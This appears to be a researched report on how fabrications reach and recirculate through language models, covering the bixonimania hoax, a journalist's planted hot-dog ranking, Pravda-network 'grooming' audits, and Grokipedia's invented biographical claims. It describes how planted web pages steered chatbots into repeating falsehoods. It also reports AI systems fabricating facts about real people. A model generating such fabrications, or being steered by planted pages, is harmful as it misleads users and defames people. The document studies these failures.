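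Each biography had six sentences, and the researchers drew each sentence from about 50 templates. They wanted to know whether a model could answer questions about a person, which is harder than continuing a biography from its training data. A model might reproduce "was born on October 2, 1996" in its usual place in the biography and still fail to answer a question about that person's birth date.

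*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used similar biographies and compared ways of presenting them. Shuffling the order of the facts each time was critical, and the model also needed some variation in wording. A likely reason is that if the birthday always follows the same sentence, a model can learn to predict it from that sentence without linking it to the person's name.

Researchers therefore count exposures to a fact rather than copies of a text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later paper in the same series, tested models after 100 and 1,000 exposures to each fact. Its templates allow about 11 trillion different biographies of each person, so the same birthday could appear 1,000 times in training without any biography being repeated. A language model had written another set of biographies in several versions, so 1,000 exposures took only 25 passes through that data.

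These are the numbers the researchers chose for their experiments, not minimums. There is probably no single minimum, because learning seems to be gradual, as tests by Kandpal and colleagues suggested for real facts. Larger and newer models need fewer repetitions, but nobody can say how many web pages would make a model certain to learn a false claim about a schoolteacher.

The results on variety do suggest that models learn effectively from the loop. The blogger, the journalist and the Wikipedia editor would each describe the moss handbook in different words and put it in a different place among the other facts about her, so their texts would be more like the varied biographies than a thousand identical reprints.

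### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Several models show clear traces of one real error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, but there is no vegetative kind. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) followed the phrase back to two 1950s articles in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitized them read straight across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right.

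The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, apparently for an unrelated reason. It was probably a translation error, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the old articles to continue. GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3, released in 2020, did so consistently. For one passage, the 17 most likely continuations from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained it. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, that these tests let the team work out roughly when the error entered the training data. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, they identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely route. GPT-4o and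 Claude 3.5, both now several generations old, still produced the phrase.

This is good evidence that a scanning error can get into a model and reappear in later ones. It doesn't show how many copies were needed, because the scanned articles may have been on many websites. Prompting a model with the surrounding text is also an easy test of memory, like asking for the next line of a biography. A model that passes it might not recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a student.

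We also don't know how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model. It became more common in the 2020s. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suspected that a model had picked it up and that an Iranian network of fraudsters had then plagiarized the model's output. But the first Iranian papers came out before GPT-3, and the same translation error could have happened more than once.

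A Russian chemist had noticed the phrase in one paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. The publisher retracted that paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the company said the editor-in-chief considered it shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

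The chemist could spot the error without knowing its source because the words make no sense together. Snoswell and colleagues could then search for the phrase and test models on it because almost nobody would write it by chance. But "She published a handbook of mosses in 1871" is an ordinary sentence, and a model that produced it might have learned it from the blogger's post or made it up again.

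## Falsehoods planted on the live web

Researchers and journalists have tested whether AI products repeat false claims from the web by publishing falsehoods too odd for a model to produce by chance, then asking the products about them. The best-known example is an invented disease called bixonimania.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had been teaching students how language models are built. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few people understood where the data came from, so she wanted an example that would leave "breadcrumbs" through the whole system. Most of her students worked in health, so her team invented a skin condition that supposedly caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids in people who looked at screens for too long.

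The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024, then two preprints, papers that have not been peer-reviewed, in April and May. After talking to doctors and patients about how to avoid doing harm, they filled the papers with signs that they were fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name roughly means "lying loser", worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. One paper stated that it and its 50 patients were entirely made up. The acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the Sideshow Bob Foundation was listed as the source of some of the funding. *Bixonimania*, by aicentral, points out that the condition's name was also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions.

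Osmanovic Thunström expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of chatbots' answers and thought the blog posts were probably too few to matter, but she was wrong about both. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several early answers from a report in *Nature*, and Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds the later ones.

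| Date | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | Bixonimania is "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| April 2024 | Google Gemini | Excessive exposure to blue light causes it |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Advice on whether a user's symptoms might be bixonimania |
| Within months | Perplexity | Bixonimania is a real condition |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT | It is "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" |
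| A few days later | ChatGPT | It is real |

Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot would go through conjunctivitis and allergies, ask about screens, and suggest other kinds of discoloration. It would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled out everything else.

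*Nature* exposed the experiment in April 2026, and several AI systems then began to give corrected answers. OpenAI had told the magazine that its technology was getting better at providing accurate medical information. That may be true, but the corrections are weak evidence for it. The preprint server had taken down both papers, and a search for the disease now turned up news stories and a Wikipedia article explaining that it was fake. Even a model no better than its predecessors at detecting falsehoods would have given more accurate answers with access to those pages. Such pages exist only for fabrications that someone has discovered or admitted.

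### The journal article that cited it

In the meantime, a medical journal had also treated the disease as real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. The article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, on 27 November 2024. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites a source for this. (POM, or periorbital melanosis, is the medical term for the dark circles.)

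The invented disease fitted what the doctors had found. Their patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones, so a condition caused by screens would have seemed plausible. Barnhart had caught some of the invented botanists because their lives contradicted facts he already knew. The disease raised no such conflict, so the only way to discover the problem was to open the preprint.

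Osmanovic Thunström told the fact-checking outlet SEE Check that the doctors had probably asked an AI model for rare conditions to include, then checked that the reference looked legitimate without reading it. She was guessing, and the doctors could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search. If she is right, the claim passed from a web page to a model to a journal, and training a model on the journal article would complete the retraining loop. She also believes the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That may be true, but Copilot and Gemini had already described the disease confidently seven months before the article came out.

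*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. By then, the claim had been in the medical literature for 16 months. According to Tangermann, the retraction notice identified "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

Retellings of the hoax introduced new errors. A popular social media thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral explains, that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. But aicentral also makes an error, placing the retraction "nearly two years" after publication, and SEE Check misspells the name of the disease throughout.

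### When the question contains the falsehood

A model may accept an invented detail even if nobody has ever published it. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave models patient descriptions that each contained one false detail, such as a nonexistent medical test. The models treated the detail as real in 50–82% of their answers. A one-line warning that the description might contain errors reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

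When a chatbot confidently describes bixonimania to someone who asks about it by name, it may have found the blog posts, or it may have invented a description to fit the question. To tell which, the team would have needed a control, such as a second invented disease that they published nothing about but asked about in the same words. Without one, we can't say how many of the answers to questions that named bixonimania were due to the planted pages.

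The answers to questions about symptoms don't have this weakness, because a model that had never come across the word "bixonimania" would almost certainly not suggest it to somebody with sore eyes. They are therefore the best evidence that the planted pages had an effect, although some of them came only after a long and rather leading conversation.

Asking which mosses the schoolteacher's 1871 handbook covered involves the same kind of false premise, since the handbook never existed. A warning might help there too, but the person who asks usually believes the book existed and has no reason to add one, so the developer would have to build it in.

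### Hot dogs and traffic police

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write and that Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that wasn't fooled.

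Germain had chosen an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. His page therefore had practically no competition. It would be obvious to anyone visiting the page that Germain had ranked himself first, but an AI summary doesn't make this obvious.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but he was still the champion when he checked. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his claim, including some blog posts and his own BBC article, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. If so, the first falsehood to fill a void may be hard for a second one to dislodge, and debunking a claim can add to its apparent support. But this was only one attempt, and there could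 easily be another explanation.

Germain also invented several people for a second article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and gave each officer a police department and a reason for being famous. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who was interviewing him for Scientific American, typed the topic into Google during the recording. The AI summary described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops, and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. Her search was partly a false-premise question, since it assumed that such officers existed, but the summary is very unlikely to have produced those names by chance. The hot dog story had already been in the news, but Google still repeated a similar invention from the same website.

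We should be careful about estimating a success rate from such stories. A journalist whose invention no chatbot repeats usually has nothing to write about, so the failures are less likely to reach us. (Notopoulos's did, because she was responding to a success.)

### From a disease to a person

Much of this probably applies to an invented Victorian. When a name is new, a search system can find only the planted pages, whether the name belongs to a disease, a police officer or a schoolteacher. The police officers required only one page on a personal website, without a fake university or a preprint.

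But people can come across a disease without knowing its name, because many people have sore eyes and ask about them. Hardly anyone will come across the schoolteacher unless they ask about her by name or about something like Victorian women who studied mosses, so a false claim about her would reach far fewer readers.

The false claim about the moss handbook would also be harder to disprove than bixonimania. A dermatologist who has never heard of bixonimania has good reason to doubt it, but nobody expects to have heard of the schoolteacher. Bixonimania was also entirely fake, whereas the handbook is one false detail in an otherwise accurate account, so a reader who checks the other details may trust the handbook too.

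People also have less reason to lie about her than about a product. Germain cites a study of people asking ChatGPT for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Nobody makes money from a dead schoolteacher's list of publications, so false claims about her are more likely to begin as a hallucination or an honest mistake. A search system has no obvious way to treat an honest mistake differently from a planted falsehood.

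### Data voids or deliberate seeding

The hot dog article was deliberately planted in a data void, so it doesn't show whether the planting or the void matters more. Researchers have argued about this question in the case of the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

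In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard took this as a sign of "grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods in the hope that models will learn or find them. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, the small audit that found support for false claims in only 5% of answers, was a response to that report. It objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they flagged it as disinformation.

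On 22 April 2025, the researchers put the same 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Manchester and four times in Bern. They reasoned that links to Pravda sites would turn up in answers to every kind of question if grooming had worked, but mainly where mainstream coverage was missing if data voids were responsible.

| Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda sites |
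|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda-linked stories | 160 | 20 |

The pattern fits the data-void explanation well. But the 416 answers amount to far fewer than 416 independent observations, because most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time and almost all the links came from Copilot. The table mainly shows how Copilot handled 13 questions on one day.

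The study also explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to support it. Two-thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, which hardly ever linked to Pravda. The researchers doubt that the chatbots were hallucinating, partly because different chatbots supported the same falsehoods. That isn't strong evidence, because the questions were based on those falsehoods, and chatbots that went along with the questions would also agree with one another.

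NewsGuard's later results are a reason to take its concerns seriously. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, chatbots repeated false claims about the news in response to 35% of questions, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, as they began searching the web for current events. Fewer refusals account for only part of the rise, because the share of false answers among the questions they did answer also rose, from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. This is consistent with web search bringing in more bad pages, though the audit wasn't designed to isolate that effect.

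A year later the results were better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods from foreign states. The AI summaries in search results did worse but still pushed back more often than not.

The 2025 audit acknowledges that deliberate seeding and data voids can work together. In 2026 NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Few reliable outlets would have published a number, but Copilot cited an article that supplied one on AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

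Governments seem to think the effort worthwhile. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* (2026) relays a Guardian report that an advertising firm used Israeli government money to create a website for a supposed American think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, apparently to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The volume shows that somebody tried, but not whether any chatbot's answers changed.

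For an obscure figure, the lack of information online matters more than whether someone plants a falsehood deliberately, because a hallucinated paragraph on a local-history blog could fill the gap by accident.

### Found by search or learned in training

Most of these tests don't show directly whether a model retrieved a planted claim or had learned it in training, but the timing helps. Germain's hot dog title appeared in chatbots' answers within a day. Developers take months to train and release a new model, so the chatbots must have found his page by searching. The title of Schneier's blog post about the experiment, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), is therefore misleading, although Germain's page may well have entered some model's training data since.

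The first answers about bixonimania came within about six weeks of the first blog post, which again points to retrieval, although Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to follow information into training data and aicentral describes it as having done so. By 2026 the pages had been online long enough for newer models to have learned from them. ChatGPT called the disease made up and then, a few days later, real. It may have searched the web one time and relied on its training the other, found different pages, or given a different answer by chance.

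A model can keep repeating a claim it has learned after the pages the claim came from are gone, so it matters whether an answer came from training or from a web search. Testers could learn more by asking each question with web search both on and off, if the product allows it.

Repeating the original experiments wouldn't be conclusive, because publishing the results changed what a search finds. On 25 February 2026, a reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted a Grok answer that described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and his article as a deliberate fake. Nobody had reported Grok's answer from before the exposure, so we can't tell whether Grok had ever presented his claim as fact. Chatbots also change, often without notice, so one month's test results may not apply the next.

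## AI fabrications found in encyclopedias, content farms and libraries

Somebody who plants a falsehood as an experiment knows what they invented and when it went online, but when a fabrication wasn't part of a test, other people have to reconstruct its history. To show that it completed the whole loop, they would need evidence that a model invented it, somebody published it, others cited or copied it, and a model then repeated it. Most known cases have evidence for only one or two of these steps.

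### AI text on Wikipedia

To estimate how much of Wikipedia comes from AI models, researchers use detectors, programs that look for wording typical of model output. Detectors sometimes flag human writing, so Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, first set each of two detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5.

At those settings, the detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles, and smaller shares of new articles in German, French and Italian. False alarms would explain about one percentage point of the English figure. The researchers treat their results as lower bounds because such strict settings miss some AI text. The flagged articles were often self-promotional, and there are probably few independent sources about people who write their own Wikipedia articles.

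Newer figures cover only the programs of Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university students write for Wikipedia as coursework. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the organization reports that a detector called Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles its programs had produced since 2022, or about 6%. A follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), covers all the text that students add, including their drafts and exercises, where most of the flagged passages turn up. The flagged share peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after the organization began emailing students whose work Pangram had flagged.

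*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* gives a much lower figure, an impact of about 1% in certain article categories. That figure isn't a share of new articles, so it doesn't contradict the other results.

None of these studies counted fabrications. But Wiki Education has found that flagged text is likely to fail a simple check, in which somebody opens the cited source and looks for the claim. Often the source exists but doesn't contain the claim. Suppose a chatbot supported the moss handbook with a footnote to a real history of Victorian botany. An editor who confirmed only that the history existed would leave the sentence in. (English Wikipedia has banned adding chatbot text to articles since March 2026, but still allows AI-assisted translation.)

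AI translation can also introduce fabrications, as the Open Knowledge Association's articles showed. Holistic News' *Ghost in the Machine* describes models that added whole paragraphs that were not in the original article. A reader who compared the two versions might think a better-informed editor had written the extra paragraphs.

Articles can also be published without a human editor. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* covers an agent that submitted articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI until editors caught it, though the complaint was about who wrote them, not about invented facts.

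### The fortress at Trabzon

In January 2023 an article appeared on English Wikipedia about Amberlihisar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed. Wikipedia keeps the full text at *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar*. According to the article, Mehmed the Conqueror built the fortress in 1466 on a hill above Trabzon, in what is now Turkey, to a design by an Armenian architect called Krikor Baghsarajian. The article has 22 references in English, Turkish and Russian, most with page numbers.

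The text contains several oddities. A Russian officer who praises the walls in his private notes is called Captain Ivan Petrovich, a first name and patronymic with no surname. According to the article, the fortress was built in 1466, yet the duration of the work "is not specified" and was probably several years. The article also describes a six-month Russian siege in 1877–78, which any history of that war would have mentioned. Since the fortress was supposedly open to the public, anybody in Trabzon could have tried to visit it, which makes the article far easier to disprove than the moss handbook.

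The volunteers who exposed it had learned to recognize the style. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, who said that editors had noticed unnatural writing and reproduced it with ChatGPT. They could then search for typical phrases. Because this method checks wording rather than facts, it can catch an invention that contradicts no other source, but it will miss one that somebody has reworded.

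TechSpot called the article a complete hallucination. That may be right, but nobody has published the prompt. A user may have asked ChatGPT about a fortress they believed was real, or asked it to make one up.

A TechSpot report and Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* also misspell the name as "Amberlisihar". Both drew on 404 Media's interview with Lebleu, and the shared misspelling is another sign that they aren't independent of each other.

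We have good evidence that the fortress article was published and fairly good evidence that a model wrote it. There is no sign that a book, newspaper or later model repeated it as fact. Wikipedia still keeps a copy online for study, with a warning at the top. A program that cuts web pages into short passages could separate most of the article from that warning.

### Smaller language editions

Automated writing on Wikipedia is much older than ChatGPT. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), the first Wikipedia bot turned US census results into articles. Programs have since produced more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user has generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

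Most of these programs probably put values from a database into ready-made sentences. Such a program can't hallucinate a village's founder, but it will copy every error in the database, perhaps into several editions.

Language models can produce more interesting articles and errors in encyclopedia editions with few people to check the text. In a language with little other text online, the encyclopedia may also make up a large part of what a model learns from.

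### How Grokipedia gets its articles

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write, opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. It now has more than six million, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Readers can suggest changes, but xAI's model, Grok, decides whether to accept them.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's original articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. They split each article into overlapping passages, used a small model to represent each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia. Those articles scored 0.90 on average, and the rest scored 0.77.

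Some Grokipedia articles without the notice were also copied from Wikipedia. The one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal repeats a grammatical error from Wikipedia, "Commissioned on 1996". Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations links to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A reader who finds the same birth date in both encyclopedias could easily mistake one source for two.

The two encyclopedias differ in what they cite. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to grade both encyclopedias' citations.

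| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

A list by Wikipedia's own editors naturally favors Wikipedia, and Triedman does contract work for part of the Wikimedia organization. But ratings from outside experts gave a similar result, with highly rated sites receiving 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

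Whether Grokipedia appears to cite more scholarly sources than Wikipedia may depend on which sites and articles are counted. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared the citations in matching articles and found that Grokipedia had the lower academic share in 69% of 1,000 pairs on heavily edited subjects. In a September 2026 comparison of 200 core topics, the figure was 88%. Both findings can be true because the top 100 sites account for only a quarter of Grokipedia's citations and the samples cover different articles.

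Neither sample provides much evidence about obscure figures. Grokipedia's launch articles matched only 12% of Wikipedia's, but that 12% received about 69% of Wikipedia's page views, so Grokipedia began with well-known subjects. It has since added what DiResta and Robertson describe as millions of minor pages that nobody visits. An error on one of those pages could last a long time.

### People who read their own entries

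PolitiFact compared some Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's. Where the wording differed, it found Grokipedia text that lacked references, had references that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. People can check biographies of themselves better than anyone else can, because they know what happened to them.

In *I do not have secret children*, the author Sue Burke (2026) goes through the 4,500-word entry about her. It credited her with a 2010 translation prize she never won. She followed the footnote to a magazine page that mentioned both her and the prize, and concluded that Grok had connected them because they were close together. The entry also placed her in Texas in the late 1970s, when she was living in Milwaukee, and gave two different totals for her short stories. Although she has no children, it stated that no available account mentioned any and that she kept her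 family life private.

The prize is an example of a model making a false claim from a real source. The magazine page exists and has her name on it, so a hurried reader might accept it as confirmation. Burke also noticed that the entry had little on the first four decades of her life, which came before most of the web. Grok was working from the documents available online, as it would be with the schoolteacher.

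In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage (2026) confirms that the basic biography in his Grokipedia entry was accurate and even included correct details that Wikipedia lacked. But a section on controversies described newspaper articles that didn't exist. According to that section, the *Washington Examiner* had demanded that he retract his coverage. In fact, he had demanded corrections from the *Examiner*, and it had made one.

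Savage thinks that Grok's instructions required criticism from a conservative point of view and that it invented some when it couldn't find enough. He inferred this from the output, and xAI may have a different explanation. But fixed headings could cause similar inventions in any biography. If every entry on a Victorian author needs a section on publications, a model might invent a book for the schoolteacher.

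He then had to prove that something had never happened. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026), he describes how a volunteer asked Grok to read his blog post and correct the entry. Grok refused, partly because the post was self-published and no independent source backed it up. Such a source would be hard to find, because newspapers don't publish lists of articles they didn't print.

The volunteer tried again with a single claim. Grokipedia had claimed that Savage's article of 30 July 2020 quoted selectively from a plea agreement, but a Justice Department press release showed that the agreement dated from August. This time Grok deleted the claim. As with the invented botanists, a well-documented date showed that the claim was false. Savage eventually got most of the other false claims corrected or removed.

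Other subjects report smaller errors. A writer in Prospect found that Grok had invented the subtitle of their first book. In November, Adair reached the conclusion stated in the title of *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), but also credited AI with being good at finding tidbits in obscure parts of the internet. That ability would be valuable for obscure figures if readers could tell the real details from the invented ones. We can't estimate an error rate from these reports, because people whose entries are accurate seldom write about them.

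For much of 2026, nobody could get a Grokipedia entry corrected. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. When the site was new, Grok had typically decided within about three minutes. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the articles. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had started checking some pages and processing suggestions again.

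Grokipedia's edit log is also a poor guide to when a claim first appeared. A mass rewrite in March seems to have removed the passages that many old suggestions referred to, and the log then relabeled accepted suggestions as rejected. For the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appear as rejected, even though the article seems to include them. Ben Zimmer was able to use Wikipedia's log to find the edit that introduced the fluffle, but someone tracing an invention on Grokipedia might have to rely on copies that outside archives happened to save.

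### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In The Guardian's tests in early 2026, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in response to just over a dozen questions. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that the site's journalists got similar citations from ChatGPT. Grokipedia came up only for obscure subjects, not for those on which its falsehoods were already notorious, as we would expect with data voids.

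One of these subjects was Sir Richard Evans, a historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia while repeating claims about him that others had already discredited. So ChatGPT passed on false claims that another company's model had published. The claims seem to be older than Grokipedia, however, so this isn't evidence that a model invented them.

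Evans had earlier tested Grokipedia. EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move* reports that he found its entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, repeated falsehoods Speer had spread about himself, which historians had already corrected in print. A correction in a book has little effect on a model that gives as much weight to the many pages still repeating the original story.

Grokipedia is a minor source overall. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, counted roughly 356,000 citations of it across several AI systems by March 2026, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports another firm's estimate that Grokipedia made up 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. An average like this would not show whether citations are concentrated in obscure subjects, where The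 Guardian found Grokipedia easily.

AI systems also cite Grokipedia much more than its traffic would suggest. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports that Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but 1,615 times as much traffic. Relative to traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. An error in Grokipedia may therefore reach most of its readers through a chatbot rather than on the site itself.

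Chatbots cited Grokipedia less often when it slipped in Google's results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* dates the start of the drop in ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews to late January or early February, and the site's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes a further fall by April. The timing suggests that the chatbots were finding Grokipedia by searching, since a lower search ranking wouldn't affect what they had learned in training.

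### Content farms

A content farm is a website that publishes many cheap articles, usually to earn money from advertisements. Language models have made these articles even cheaper to produce. Two recent studies estimated how much of the English-language web is now generated by models. Both took their pages from Common Crawl, which developers often use to train models.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran three AI detectors on 55,400 online articles and lists of at least 100 words, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed at around half since early 2025.

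Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the web pages in its July 2026 sample, which covered pages of every kind, including many too old for a chatbot to have written. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. That is lower than Graphite's 50%, partly because it includes pages from the first months after the release, when few people were publishing AI text.

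Pew also checked its detector against another, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. However, they would agree on about 90% by chance, because both classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Pew therefore warns against treating the classification of any single page as definitive, though the two detectors found reasonably similar overall shares of AI and human pages. Both detectors also carry the Pangram name, so they may make some of the same errors.

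These figures are good evidence that the web archives used in training already contain a lot of model output. They don't measure how much of it developers filter out before training, or how much of it is false. A model could have written an accurate page about the schoolteacher's baptism.

Some sites publish fabrications. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* describes Sriwijaya News, which ran an article with made-up quotes about American public opinion under the byline of the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour. The site credited her with dozens of articles a day, on topics from soccer to Bitcoin. The site of the *Indian Defense Review*, once a peer-reviewed journal on military affairs, now has articles about Atlantis and cleaning windows. A reader or program that judges a page by the site's old reputation would trust it far too much.

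In other cases, the author is invented. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a public list of AI incidents. One entry, *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025), records that *Wired* and *Business Insider* took down AI-generated articles by a journalist who didn't exist. Before that, a search for the journalist would have found bylines in two respectable outlets, more documentation than most obscure figures have.

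The clearest example of invented biographies is Halupedia, a website that openly generates false encyclopedia entries on demand. In a forum thread called *Funny and scary at the same time*, a user describes typing in a name made up on the spot, Lorena Martinorevich-Sulton. The site offered several related titles, and one click produced an entry on her as "Architect of the Obsidian Memorandum", with its own web address. The user noticed that the site didn't take older entries into account when it generated new ones. This makes its fabrications easier to detect than Zhemao's Russian history, in which the articles supported one another.

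OECD's *AI-Powered Halupedia Generates Fabricated Encyclopedia Entries, Raising Misinformation Risks* (2026) classifies Halupedia as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported harm. That seems right so far, but an entry about an invented person that a visitor creates as a joke could later be the only page on the web with that person's name.

### How a ghost reference gathers citations

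A ghost reference is a citation of a work or archival record that doesn't exist. Human authors were producing them long before chatbots, by miscopying a title or merging two papers into one. In one case, a Czech title was mistaken for an author's name, and the nonexistent O. Uplavici was even credited with a doctorate. El Louadi (2025), in *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, traces the error to a German abstract that left out the real author's name, from which it spread to a standard index of medical and veterinary zoology.

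Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, can make ghost references look real. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) explains how a citation index works.

1. The index collects papers, books and other scholarly documents.
2. Software extracts the list of references from each one.
3. It tries to match every reference to a document already in the index.
4. It counts the matches, which gives each document its number of citations.

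When a reference matches nothing in its index, Google Scholar often creates a new entry with the word "CITATION" in front of the title. The entry usually has no abstract or link to the text, because it is based only on the reference. It does have a citation count, which rises whenever another paper includes the same reference.

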